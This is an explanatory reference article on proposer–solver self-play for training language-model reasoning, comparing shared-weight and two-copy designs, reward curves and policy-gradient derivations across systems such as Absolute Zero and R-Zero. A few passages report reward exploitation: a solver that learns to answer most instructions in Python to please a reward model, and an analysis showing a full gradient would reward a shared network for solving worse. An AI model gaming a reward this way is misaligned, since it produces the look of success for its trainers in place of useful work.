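# One shared network or two separately trained copies for the proposer and solver in language-model self-play

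## What does it mean for a proposer and a solver to share weights?

Proposer–solver self-play trains language models on tasks that a language model has written. One role, the proposer, writes the tasks, such as short programs whose output must be predicted or competition-style mathematics problems. The other role, the solver, attempts them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model based on the results. Training a model to reason usually takes a large collection of problems with known answers, which people have to write and check, but self-play needs little or no such data.

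A language model's weights are the billions of numbers it uses to turn a text (the prompt) into probabilities for what comes next. Proposing and solving problems both consist of producing text, so the same weights can do both, depending on whether the prompt asks for a new problem or gives one to solve. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single network this way in *Absolute Zero*. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also began with one network, but they copied it and trained one copy to propose and the other to solve.

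When the proposer and solver share weights, an update meant to improve the proposer also changes the solver. Separately trained copies affect each other only through the tasks and scores that pass between them.

### One task, from proposal to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. When answers can be checked, the reward can simply be 1 if the final answer matches the correct one and 0 if it does not, so nobody has to grade the reasoning that led to it.

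In the type of task that Zhao and colleagues call deduction, the solver sees a program and an input and must predict the output. For example, the proposer might write a program that reads a list of whole numbers from left to right and keeps a running total, starting at zero. The program adds each even number to the total and doubles the total at each odd number. The proposer also supplies an input, the list 4, 3, 6, 5, but no answer. A Python interpreter runs the program and gets 28 (the total goes 4, 8, 14, 28). Absolute Zero discards the proposal at this stage if the program crashes, uses one of a list of risky packages, or returns different outputs on two runs.

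The algorithm now samples eight attempts from the solver. Sampling is partly random, so the attempts differ. Say two arrive at 28, five stop at 14 because they miss the last doubling, and one just adds the even numbers and answers 10. The two correct attempts earn 1 and the other six earn 0. The fraction of correct attempts, here 25%, is the task's solve rate. Absolute Zero pays the proposer 1 minus the solve rate, so 0.75, and pays nothing for a task that every attempt or no attempt gets right. (The full scheme also gives −0.5 to a wrong but well-formed response and −1 to a malformed one, which the example leaves out.)

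Running the program is an executor check, meaning that something outside the model determines the correct answer. Mathematics problems in plain language often have no such check, so R-Zero uses a majority-vote label, which treats the solver's own most frequent answer as correct. Under that rule, the label for the task above becomes 14. Five wrong attempts earn 1, the two right ones earn 0, and the measured solve rate rises to 62.5%. R-Zero's proposer reward, before a penalty for repetitive tasks, is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the measured solve rate. This again comes to 0.75. The proposer earns the same amount under either rule, but the update pushes the solver towards 28 with the executor check and towards 14 with the majority vote.

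### From reward to weights

These systems turn rewards into weight changes with a policy gradient. "Policy" is the field's word for the model seen as a source of choices: π(y | x; θ) is the probability of output y, given prompt x, under weights θ. After sampling y, the algorithm makes the change

θ ← θ + η · A · ∇ log π(y | x; θ)

where η is a small step size and ∇ log π points in the direction that raises the probability of y fastest. The factor A, the advantage, is the reward minus a baseline, usually some kind of average reward. An output that beats the baseline becomes more likely, and one that falls short becomes less likely.

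Much depends on where the baseline comes from. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a further network to estimate it, typically one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which R-Zero and several later systems use. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

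The eight attempts, as scored by the executor, have a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain by changing an output's probability, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

The proposer learns by the same rule, applied to tasks instead of answers. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) groups all the tasks that the proposer writes from one instruction, and a task becomes more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Absolute Zero uses a variant of GRPO with six baselines, one for each combination of role and task type, so the average subtracted from a solver's reward never includes a proposer's reward.

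### Why failure pays

The proposer earns reward when the solver fails because, under GRPO, the solver learns only from tasks that it sometimes gets wrong and sometimes gets right. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the task then contributes no gradient apart from the drift penalty.

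In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound on the expected improvement from a task that grows with the variance of the solver's success. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a solve rate p, that variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.09 when p is 0.1, and zero when p is 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues cite this analysis to support a proposer reward that peaks at a 50% solve rate.

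However, the calculation assumes that the reward is correct. In the example, the variance is about 0.19 with the executor's verdicts and about 0.23 with the mistaken majority label, so the wrong label makes the task look more instructive.

The same reasoning has led designers to different reward curves. Absolute Zero gives the highest reward for a task that the solver gets right only once. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to call software tools, gives the full reward across a middle band of solve rates, reduces it smoothly on both sides, and gives no difficulty reward when every attempt fails. In J-Zero, a judging model gives each answer a graded score, and the proposer's difficulty reward keeps rising as the average score falls, with no cut-off. Chu and colleagues then train the solver on the tasks whose answers received the most widely spread scores, which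 tends to exclude tasks where every attempt does equally badly.

### Alice and Bob

Researchers had one learner set tasks for another before they applied the idea to language models. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who take turns controlling the same body in a simulated world, such as a maze with a key, a door and a light switch. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then undo what Alice did or, in a variant, start where Alice started and reproduce the result.

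Bob's reward is −γt_B, where t_B is the time Bob takes and γ is a scaling constant. Alice's reward is γ · max(0, t_B − t_A), where t_A is Alice's own time. Alice gains when Bob is slow but loses by taking many steps, so Alice's best choice is the simplest task that Bob cannot yet complete. Alice's learning mattered in a toy corridor world, where replacing Alice with an agent that moved at random badly slowed Bob's progress.

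Alice and Bob did not share a network, although the paper's abstract calls them two versions of the same agent. In the experiments with neural networks, Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave them the same architecture but different parameters, started those parameters from random values, and updated each agent on its own reward. Because neither agent inherited anything from earlier training, they had less in common than the two roles in any of the language-model systems here.

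*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces the single-network design to PowerPlay, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2013 proposal for one system that keeps inventing tasks at the edge of its own ability.

### Degrees of sharing

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues for using one network because a second model takes extra memory and training two models against each other is known to be unstable. The paper adds that self-play with a single network works well in competitive games whose players choose from the same set of actions, and that two language models meet this condition because both produce text. The analogy is loose, because both players in a game such as Go are trying to do the same thing, whereas writing a hard problem and solving one are different tasks.

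*Multi-Agent Evolve* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one network a third role, judging both the questions and the answers. It computes a separate baseline for each role, then updates the shared weights for all three at once.

Adapters are a middle option between one network and two. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights attached to a frozen base model. The usual kind, LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds a correction built from two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 entries, a correction of rank 32 needs 256,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) uses adapters to train populations of proposers and solvers, four of each in the main experiment. The base takes up tens of gigabytes and each adapter only tens of megabytes, so using a single network instead would save little memory. Because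 the base is frozen, updating one adapter cannot change another, and in that respect the adapters behave like separate copies.

| System | Source | Weights behind the roles | What scores an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Zhao and colleagues | One network, a prompt for each role | Python executor |
| Language Self-Play | Kuba and colleagues | One network, a prompt for each role | A separate reward model, plus a quality score from the frozen starting model |
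| Multi-Agent Evolve | Chen and colleagues | One network, a prompt for each role | The same network, prompted as judge |
| PopuLoRA | Creus Castanyer and colleagues | An adapter for each agent on one frozen base | Python executor |
| R-Zero | Huang and colleagues | Two full copies of one base | Majority vote of the solver's answers |
| Tool-R0 | Acikgoz and colleagues | Two full copies of one base | Match with the answer the proposer supplied |
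| J-Zero | Chu and colleagues | Two full copies of one base | A judging model trained alongside |

The last column varies as much as the one before it. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, for example, differ in whether they share weights, how they check answers and what kind of task they use, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of sharing. Isolating it requires an experiment that trains the same system with and without shared weights.

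### What two copies still have in common

Two separately trained copies start as the same network, with the same knowledge, gaps and errors from pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text). Self-play then makes them only slightly different. In each round of R-Zero, for example, the proposer receives 5 update steps and the solver 15, with a penalty on both for straying from a reference model.

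The two copies diverge during training, and J-Zero depends on this difference. To train the judge, Chu and colleagues give both copies the same task and the same answering prompt. They label the solver's answer as the better one because only the solver has practised answering. With a single shared network, the comparison would be uninformative, since both answers would come from the same weights and the same prompt.

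Starting from the same base model limits which errors the proposer and solver can correct. Suppose the base model learned something false about how a function works during pretraining. The proposer may build a task around that error, and the solver, which inherited it, may give the expected wrong answer on most attempts. A majority vote would then confirm the error, while running the code would catch it. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that without outside guidance such models reinforce their own biases, and that their tasks drift towards familiar material because the models' underlying knowledge is fixed. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that self-play without an outside source of information cannot produce challenges beyond what the model already knows.

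Separate copies have the same problem. R-Zero trains two full copies, and the accuracy of its majority-vote labels, judged against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, although the questions also got harder. The proposer starts with no knowledge that the solver's base model lacked, so any benefit from separate weights has to come from what training does to each copy afterwards.

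The arrangement that produces the better solver, with the tasks, the answer check and the amount of training held fixed, may not be the one in which each role learns more about the other. A separate proposer receives no information about the solver except a score for each task. In a shared network, every change to the solver also changes the proposer, which might make it better at judging which tasks are hard for the solver, or might only make the two roles less distinct. Even a proposer that could predict the solver perfectly would not necessarily teach it well, since it could use the same knowledge to write tasks that the solver always gets right.

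## How do Absolute Zero and R-Zero train the two roles?

Absolute Zero updates both roles together, 500 times in total. In each round of R-Zero, the proposer trains against a solver whose weights stay fixed and then writes thousands of questions. The solver then trains on the questions that pass a filter. The main R-Zero results come after three rounds.

### Absolute Zero's task store

Absolute Zero keeps every valid task that its proposer writes. For most tasks, it stores a program, an input, and the output Python returns when it runs the program on that input. The proposer receives some of these triples whenever it writes a new task, so the store needs contents before training can start. Zhao and colleagues put in a single triple, whose program returns its input unchanged. The base model then writes more programs and inputs, and Python computes the outputs, until the store holds four batches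 of triples. The model's weights do not change during this stage.

The store's starting contents seem to matter little for programming and somewhat more for mathematics. Zhao and colleagues tried filling the store with programs from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, instead of the model's own programs. Coding scores were higher early in training but levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores ended lower.

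### Three kinds of task from one program

Besides deduction tasks, like the example with the running total, Absolute Zero trains on two other kinds of task.

In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output and must find an input that produces that output. The example program, which adds even numbers and doubles the total at odd ones, returns 28 for the list 4, 3, 6, 5, but also for a list containing only 28. Because more than one input can work, the check runs the program on the solver's input and accepts it if the output matches.

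In induction, the solver must write the program. The proposer takes a program from the store, writes a set of new inputs for it and adds a short message describing what it does. Python computes the outputs. The solver sees the message and half of the input–output pairs, and its program must also reproduce the other half. Suppose the visible pairs map [2] to 2 and [1, 2] to 2. A program that adds up the even numbers fits both, but it fails on a hidden pair that maps [2, 1] to 4.

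The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 32.0 on mathematics benchmarks when trained on deduction tasks alone, and 38.4 when trained on all three kinds of task. Its coding scores hardly differed (54.6 and 55.2).

### One Absolute Zero iteration

For deduction and abduction, the proposer's prompt contains six past triples, drawn at random from the store, and instructions to write a program that differs from them. The instructions also specify a task that takes many steps of reasoning, describe the result as an IQ test for a "test subject", and list packages the program may not use. The prompt doesn't describe the solver's past successes or failures, so the proposer gets information about the solver only through the reward.

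Replacing the past examples with a fixed prompt lowered the mathematics average from 38.4 to 33.1 and the coding average from 55.2 to 54.4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the proposer to cover a wider range of problems. They also tried favouring recent examples, but saw signs of collapse and went back to drawing from the whole store with equal probability.

Python then checks each proposal. An induction proposal passes only if all its inputs produce valid outputs. All valid tasks enter the store, whatever reward they later earn. If the proposer writes too few valid tasks to fill the solver's batch, the algorithm fills the rest with old ones.

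Absolute Zero uses eight solver attempts per task to determine the proposer's reward. For the weight update, its published settings list one sampled output per prompt. GRPO would need more than one, because it compares outputs for the same prompt, but Absolute Zero's baselines average over outputs from many prompts.

The solver receives the proposer's program with any comments included. Zhao and colleagues expected that removing the comments would make the tasks usefully harder, but performance dropped significantly. They think comments can carry hints from proposer to solver that make some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. If so, the proposer affects a task's difficulty through both the problem it chooses and how much it explains.

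### Format penalties and the joint update

Absolute Zero gives either the proposer or the solver a penalty of −1 for a malformed response. The proposer earns between 0 and 0.875 for a valid task. Absolute Zero treats a proposal as correctly formatted only if it passes all of Python's checks, so a program that crashes counts as malformed even if its layout is correct.

These penalties shape what the proposer learns early on. Writing a valid program instead of an invalid one raises the reward from −1 to at least 0, while choosing the ideal difficulty for a valid program adds at most 0.875. A proposer that often writes broken programs therefore has more to gain from learning to write valid ones than from judging what the solver finds hard.

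A small replication shows how long this can last. In *reproducing absolute zero*, Wingard describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on a narrow class of number problems in a five-day project. The proposer's reward stayed negative until about step 180 of 200, when the model learned the required format, and then rose to about zero. A valid task earns zero when the solver always succeeds or always fails on it, so the proposer had probably learned very little about difficulty by the end of the run. The solver's accuracy on held-out problems had been climbing but fell at about the time the model learned the format. Wingard suspects that learning to format questions made the model worse at answering them. That would be interference between the roles, but the drop could also be due to chance, since this was a single short run.

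Each Absolute Zero update uses 384 outputs, 64 for each combination of role and task type. The training objective adds the two roles' rewards, and a single step updates the weights they share. The objective includes no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

The tasks become harder over time. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) sampled 800 deduction tasks from different points in an Absolute Zero run and gave them all to the same 7-billion-parameter models, with eight attempts per task. The models solved tasks from later in training less often. Because the models did not change, the difference must come from the tasks.

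### One R-Zero round

R-Zero's proposer, which Huang and colleagues call the Challenger, receives a fixed prompt with no past examples. The instructions are to write a new competition mathematics problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, and to give its answer. R-Zero uses the solver's majority vote as the label instead of the proposer's answer.

In R-Zero, the solver answers each proposed question ten times with its weights frozen. The proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the fraction of answers that agree with the most common one. A question that lacks the required tags gets a reward of 0, and so does a well-formed question on which all ten answers agree. In Absolute Zero, the rewards for those two cases differ by a full point.

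R-Zero then subtracts a penalty for repetition. It groups the questions in a batch by how much their wording overlaps, and each question's penalty is the fraction of the batch that falls in its group. If a quarter of the batch is variations on one problem, each of them loses 0.25, though no reward falls below zero. Removing the penalty lowered the average score on mathematics benchmarks from 49.07 to 45.76. The penalty encourages variety, as the past examples do in Absolute Zero, but only within a batch. Nothing in the reward discourages the proposer from rewriting a question from an earlier round.

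After five steps of this training, R-Zero freezes the proposer's weights and has it write 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and R-Zero keeps the question only if three to seven of those answers match the most common one. Eight or more matches suggest that the question is too easy. If only one or two match, the question may be ambiguous or badly posed, and the most common answer, which serves as the label, is little better than a guess.

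The filter uses only agreement between answers, so it cannot remove a mistake that most of the answers share. A question on which seven answers agree passes whether their shared result is right or wrong, and the proposer's reward would be 0.6 in both cases, before the repetition penalty.

The solver now trains for fifteen steps on the questions that remain. It writes five answers to each question and earns reward for those that match the stored label. Each label is the answer the solver gave most often before these steps, so the training pushes it to give that answer more often. The updated solver then becomes the frozen solver for the next round.

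R-Zero freezes the solver while training the proposer, which gives the proposer a stable target. During the proposer's five steps, the same question earns about the same score each time, apart from random variation in the solver's answers and the repetition penalty. In Absolute Zero, the solver changes after every update. But R-Zero's difficulty measurements go out of date as the solver trains. At its fifteenth step, the solver is still working through questions chosen to suit it before its first step.

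R-Zero's questions also become harder. Huang and colleagues tested the solver from the end of the first round on questions from each of the three rounds, grading its answers against GPT-4o's. It scored 59% on the first round's questions and 47% on the third's.

### Comparing the two proposer rewards

The table gives both rewards for eight attempts, leaving out format and repetition penalties. R-Zero uses ten attempts, but using the same number for both makes the rewards easier to compare. The count is the number of correct attempts for Absolute Zero and the number that agree with the most common answer for R-Zero.

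| Count out of 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| R-Zero | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Absolute Zero also gives the proposer a reward of 0 when none of the solver's attempts is correct. R-Zero counts the answers that match the most common one, so its count is never 0.

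From four upwards, R-Zero's reward is exactly twice Absolute Zero's. Both algorithms divide rewards by their standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of a constant factor, so in this range the two rewards push the proposer in the same direction. Below four, the rewards move in opposite directions, so going from four to two raises Absolute Zero's from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers R-Zero's from 1 to 0.5.

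The table might suggest that Absolute Zero's proposer does best with tasks that the solver almost never solves. However, the proposer cannot choose the count. It can only choose a task, and the count then depends on chance. Suppose the solver has a true probability s of solving a task and makes n independent attempts. The average fraction of correct attempts is s, so a reward of 1 minus that fraction would average 1 − s. This figure needs one correction. When every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − s)ⁿ, the simple formula would pay 1, but Absolute Zero pays 0. (When every attempt succeeds, the formula already gives 0.) The expected reward is therefore

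E = (1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ

Setting the derivative of the expected reward to zero gives n(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ = 1. For n = 8, the expected reward peaks at 0.65, when the true solve rate is about 0.26. It is 0.53 for a task the solver gets right one time in eight, slightly more than the 0.50 for a task it gets right half the time. At a solve rate of 1%, it falls to 0.07, because all eight attempts usually fail.

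The difficulty that the reward favours therefore depends on the number of attempts. The best solve rate would be about 0.37 with four attempts and about 0.17 with sixteen. This is because the proposer is rewarded only if the task is solved at least once, and more attempts make that more likely for a very hard task.

The expected reward also changes slowly near its peak. With eight attempts per task, tasks with true solve rates from one in eight to one half all earn between about 0.50 and 0.65 on average. The reward for a task at the peak varies from one set of attempts to the next with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so the proposer needs many tasks to learn from such small differences in the average.

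*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes the same flattening in a system where one shared network plants bugs in real software and learns to repair them. A proposer reward that used the solve rate had a slight, largely negligible advantage over one that only checked whether the bug was valid. The paper suggests that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what makes a bug hard.

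The shape of the curve also had only a small effect in a test by Chae and colleagues. When they put R-Zero's reward into Absolute Zero and changed nothing else, validation accuracy ended 2% lower. They conclude that R-Zero's gains must come from other parts of its design. Python still decided which answers were correct, though, so the test measured only the effect of the curve.

R-Zero itself applies the curve to agreement among the solver's answers, and this changes which tasks it rewards. A solver might answer one question correctly 20% of the time and give the same wrong answer the other 80%, while for another question these percentages are reversed. R-Zero's expected reward is the same for both questions because the answers split in the same proportions. Absolute Zero, with its eight attempts, would give an average reward of 0.63 for the first question and 0.20 for the second.

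### Differences besides weight sharing

The two systems differ in almost every part of the loop.

| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Source of correct answers | Python | The solver's most common answer |
| What the proposer's score measures | Correctness over 8 attempts | Agreement over 10 answers |
| Proposer reward | 1 − solve rate, or 0 if all or no attempts succeed | 1 − 2\|p − ½\|, less a repetition penalty |
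| Reward for a malformed proposal | −1 | 0 |
| Order of updates | Both roles in one step | 5 proposer steps, then 15 solver steps |
| Task domain | Three kinds of Python task | Competition mathematics in words |
| Task memory | A growing store, with six past examples in most prompts | None, with a new pool of questions each round |
| Task filter | Any valid task, whatever its difficulty | Only questions with 3 to 7 of 10 answers in agreement |
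| Baseline for the update | Outputs from the same role and kind of task | Outputs from the same prompt |
| Penalty for drifting from a reference model | None | Applied to both roles |
| Length of training | 500 joint steps | 15 proposer and 45 solver steps over three rounds |

Most of these choices do not depend on whether the roles share weights. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the self-play loop with one set of weights for each role but notes that the two sets may be the same, as they are in its coding experiments. It introduces a different proposer reward, and treats 1 minus the solve rate as a common proposer reward for the loop in general.

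Other systems combine these features differently. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains one shared network in joint updates, as in Absolute Zero, but its proposer reward peaks at a 50% solve rate, as in R-Zero. The proposer writes questions from documents that the solver cannot see, and the correct answers come from those documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) starts its proposer and solver from the same base model and trains them in alternation, like R-Zero, but the two learn to answer questions with the help of an external search environment.

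Absolute Zero and R-Zero differ in so many ways that the published benchmark results cannot isolate the effect of sharing weights. Huang and colleagues report higher mathematics averages for R-Zero than for Absolute Zero on all four base models they tried. But R-Zero trains on mathematics problems written in words, which resemble those benchmarks much more closely than Absolute Zero's Python programs do. That difference alone could produce the gap, and so could several others in the table. Some might instead lower R-Zero's scores and hide a larger benefit from separate weights.

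Huang and colleagues also set out to test the effect of sharing alone with a single-network version of R-Zero, but sharing requires another change to the procedure. The two-copy version can train the proposer while the current solver stays fixed. When both roles share a network, every proposer update also changes the solver, so only a copy saved before the update can stay fixed.

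## Whose reward does an update to shared weights serve?

When one network plays both roles, the proposer's reward depends on the shared weights through both the tasks the network proposes and how often it solves them. A change to the weights could therefore raise this reward by making the tasks harder or by making the network worse at solving them. Standard training algorithms compute the proposer's update only from the weights' effect on which tasks are proposed. The update can still change how well the network solves tasks, but only as a side effect.

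### Splitting the proposer's derivative

The derivation below and the toy example after it are this reference's own. They need only the product rule and the policy gradient.

Let θ be the weights and P(τ; θ) the probability that the network proposes task τ. Let R(τ; θ) be the average reward that τ earns the proposer, given how well the network currently solves it. The proposer's expected reward, summed over all possible tasks, is

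J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) · R(τ; θ)

and its derivative has two terms:

∇J(θ) = Σ R(τ; θ) · ∇P(τ; θ) + Σ P(τ; θ) · ∇R(τ; θ)

The task-choice term, which contains ∇P, gives the change in reward when the network proposes different tasks but solves each one as well as before. The solving term, which contains ∇R, gives the change when the network proposes the same tasks but solves them better or worse. If the reward for a task is 1 − s, where s is its solve rate, then ∇R = −∇s, and the solving term points towards a lower solve rate.

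Absolute Zero's reward complicates this slightly, because its expected value is highest when the true solve rate is about 26%. The solving term would therefore push accuracy down on tasks the network solves more often than that, and up on tasks it solves less often. For a task the network solves half the time, losing one percentage point of accuracy would add about 0.009 to the expected reward.

A policy gradient estimates only the task-choice term. Because ∇P equals P · ∇log P, the algorithm can sample tasks, multiply each task's ∇log P by the reward it earned, and average the results. It treats each reward as a constant and never computes how that reward would change with the weights.

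Omitting the solving term makes no difference for a separate proposer. The solve rate depends on the solver's weights, which the proposer's update cannot change, so the term is zero.

### A toy example with three parameters

Suppose a network can propose only two tasks, one hard and one easy. It always solves the easy task, so proposing that task earns no reward, while proposing the hard task earns 1 − s. The parameter u affects only proposing, v affects only solving, and w affects both. The network proposes the hard task with probability σ(u + w) and solves it with probability σ(v + w), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). All three parameters start at 0, so both probabilities start at ½. The slope of σ at 0 is ¼.

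The proposer's expected reward is σ(u + w) · [1 − σ(v + w)], and its derivatives at the starting point are as follows.

| | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-choice term (reward treated as a constant) | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Solving term | 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 |
| Full derivative | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |

Following the full derivative would lower v and make the network worse at the hard task. It would leave w unchanged, because a higher w makes the network both propose and solve the hard task more often, and the two effects on the reward cancel. Standard training instead leaves v unchanged and raises w.

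A step of size η raises w by η/8, which raises the solve rate by about η/32. With η = 0.32, the solve rate goes from 50% to 51%. The proposer's update has improved the solver, although it was not calculated to do so.

If w instead enters the solver with a minus sign, the network solves the hard task with probability σ(v − w). The task-choice term and the update are the same as before, but the solve rate now falls by about η/32. This side effect on the solve rate, whether a rise or a fall, is the cross-role effect. Its sign depends on how the two roles use the weights they share.

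With separate copies, the proposer and solver each have their own w. The proposer's update changes only the proposer's w, so the solve rate stays at 50%. The solver changes only later, when it trains on the proposed tasks.

The same reasoning applies to a network with billions of weights. If g is the direction of the proposer's update, the solve rate on a task changes by about η times the inner product of g and ∇s. A positive inner product means transfer, and a negative one interference. Acikgoz and colleagues cite interference between gradients as a reason for the separate copies in Tool-R0, but the algebra alone does not determine whether interference is more common than transfer.

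### The missing term in published systems

Many papers write the proposer's objective as if the roles had separate weights, whether or not they do. *CompassPlay* uses φ for the proposer's parameters and θ for the solver's, and maximizes the proposer's reward over φ alone, but in its coding experiments φ and θ are the same weights. Its reward also depends on θ in a more complicated way than a solve rate does. The reward compares two gradients of the solver's loss, one for the proposed task and one for a set of reference problems, and is higher when they point in similar directions. The system computes this score at the current weights and then uses it as a fixed number.

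*Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024) makes the same choice explicitly. One language model plays both attacker and defender in a word game. The paper derives the attacker's update with the defender fixed at an earlier version of the weights, so the derivative has no term for making the defender play worse.

Systems with two sets of weights need no such step. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) defines a separate policy and objective for each role, and the two objectives are partly opposed. In *INFUSER* (2026), the proposer earns reward when training on its questions improves the solver on a target set of problems. That reward depends heavily on the solver's weights, but the proposer can influence those weights only through the questions it writes.

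If the proposer and solver share weights, an update for one role can affect the other even when the roles are trained in turn. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) first updates one shared model on the proposer's reward, then uses the updated model to generate problems for the solver's training. Any benefit or harm to solving from the proposer's update is therefore present before the solver's update begins.

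### What happens if the two rewards are added

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues state a single objective for both roles, the proposer's reward plus λ times the solver's reward, where λ sets the balance between finding useful tasks and solving them. The following calculation, which is also this reference's own, sets λ to 1 and leaves out the format penalties.

Take a task that the solver gets right in a fraction s of its attempts, with at least one success. The proposer earns 1 − s, and the solver's average reward is s. The total is

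(1 − s) + s = 1

for every such task. A task with one success in eight attempts contributes exactly as much as a task with seven. Taken literally, the joint objective does not prefer hard tasks.

The two roles' rewards for a task add up to 1 unless the solver fails every attempt, in which case neither role gets any reward and the total is 0. This lowers the expected total most for hard tasks. If the solver makes eight independent attempts at a task with true solve rate s, the expected total is the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − s)⁸. That is 0.57 for a task with a 10% solve rate and more than 0.99 for one with a 50% solve rate.

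For tasks with at least one success, the total reward is 1 − (1 − λ)s, so a λ below 1 favours hard tasks and a λ above 1 favours easy ones. Absolute Zero's full scheme also gives −0.5 for a wrong but well-formed answer. With λ = 1, this changes the total to 0.5 + 0.5s, which favours easy tasks.

The bug-planting system in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* gives a similar result. Its solver earns +1 for a successful repair and −1 for a failed one, which averages 2s − 1, where s is the solver's success rate. For a bug that the solver sometimes repairs, the proposer earns 1 − (1 + α)s, where α is a constant. The two rewards add up to (1 − α)s, so their sum is higher for easier bugs whenever α is below 1.

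These systems can still learn to propose hard tasks, because their updates do not follow the derivative of the sum of the two rewards. That derivative would credit a proposal with the solver's reward as well as the proposer's, and it would include the effect of solving ability on the proposer's reward. Role-by-role training leaves out both effects. It multiplies a proposal's ∇log P by the proposer's reward alone and an answer's ∇log P by the solver's reward alone, so a proposal is reinforced more when the task is harder.

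In the toy example, if the solver earns 1 for each success, the combined expected reward is 1 whatever the values of u, v and w, so its derivative with respect to each is zero. Crediting each output only with its own role's reward instead gives 1/8 for u, 1/8 for v and 1/4 for w. Training therefore changes all three parameters, even though this cannot change the combined expected reward.

### Language Self-Play's summed loss

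Language Self-Play trains a model to follow instructions, using one network both to write the instructions and to respond to them. Kuba and colleagues begin with a game in which the solver maximizes a reward and the proposer minimizes it. A single set of weights cannot maximize and minimize the same quantity, so the algorithm has to separate the two aims without using separate weights.

One approach is to compute separate advantages for the proposer and the solver. In each round, the proposer writes several instructions and the solver gives several responses to each. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average for that instruction. An instruction's advantage is the average reward across all instructions minus the average for that one. If responses to one instruction average 0.8 and responses to another average 0.4, the overall average is 0.6, so the easier instruction gets −0.2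 and the harder one gets +0.2.

The algorithm turns these advantages into two losses, multiplies the proposer's loss by a coefficient, adds it to the solver's, and takes one step on the total. Each loss multiplies the advantage, treated as a constant, by the probability of an output divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio always equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log π.

In the basic version of the game, the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average reward, so the two roles' expected rewards cancel completely when added with equal weights. Adding these losses still produces an update because the proposer's reward is applied to the instructions and the solver's reward to the responses.

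Kuba and colleagues give two practical reasons for using one model. The first is that it saves memory, which is true, although adapters can achieve much of the same saving. The second is that training two models against each other is unstable. For this the paper cites work on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. The image generator learns from derivatives that pass through its opponent, whereas a proposer trained by policy gradient receives only a score, so the same difficulties may not arise.

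Sharing weights did not guarantee stability either. In some runs, the game eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, for instance, the solver learned to answer most instructions in Python, whether or not that was useful. The researchers added a quality score from the frozen starting model to both roles' rewards, and report that training could then continue effectively indefinitely.

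The quality score made little difference when training started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, with GPT-4o as judge, the trained model beat the original on 40.1% of prompts without the score and 40.6% with it. Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, reached 40.9%. When self-play started from the Alpaca-trained model instead, the win rate fell to 40.0% without the quality score and rose to 43.1% with it. Neither experiment included a version with two models, so the results support the quality score more directly than sharing weights.

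### When opposing rewards cancel in the update itself

When the roles have opposite interests, each output must be credited with only one role's reward. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proves what happens otherwise in a two-player zero-sum game. The model writes a single response that contains a strategy for each player. The algorithm scores the response once for each player, giving it rewards r and −r, and puts all the rewards into one GRPO group.

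The group's mean reward is then exactly zero, so the same response receives one advantage of r/σ and another of −r/σ, where σ is here the group's standard deviation. Both multiply the same ∇log π, so they cancel in every batch, not just on average. Only a penalty for drifting from a reference model, if there is one, can still change the weights.

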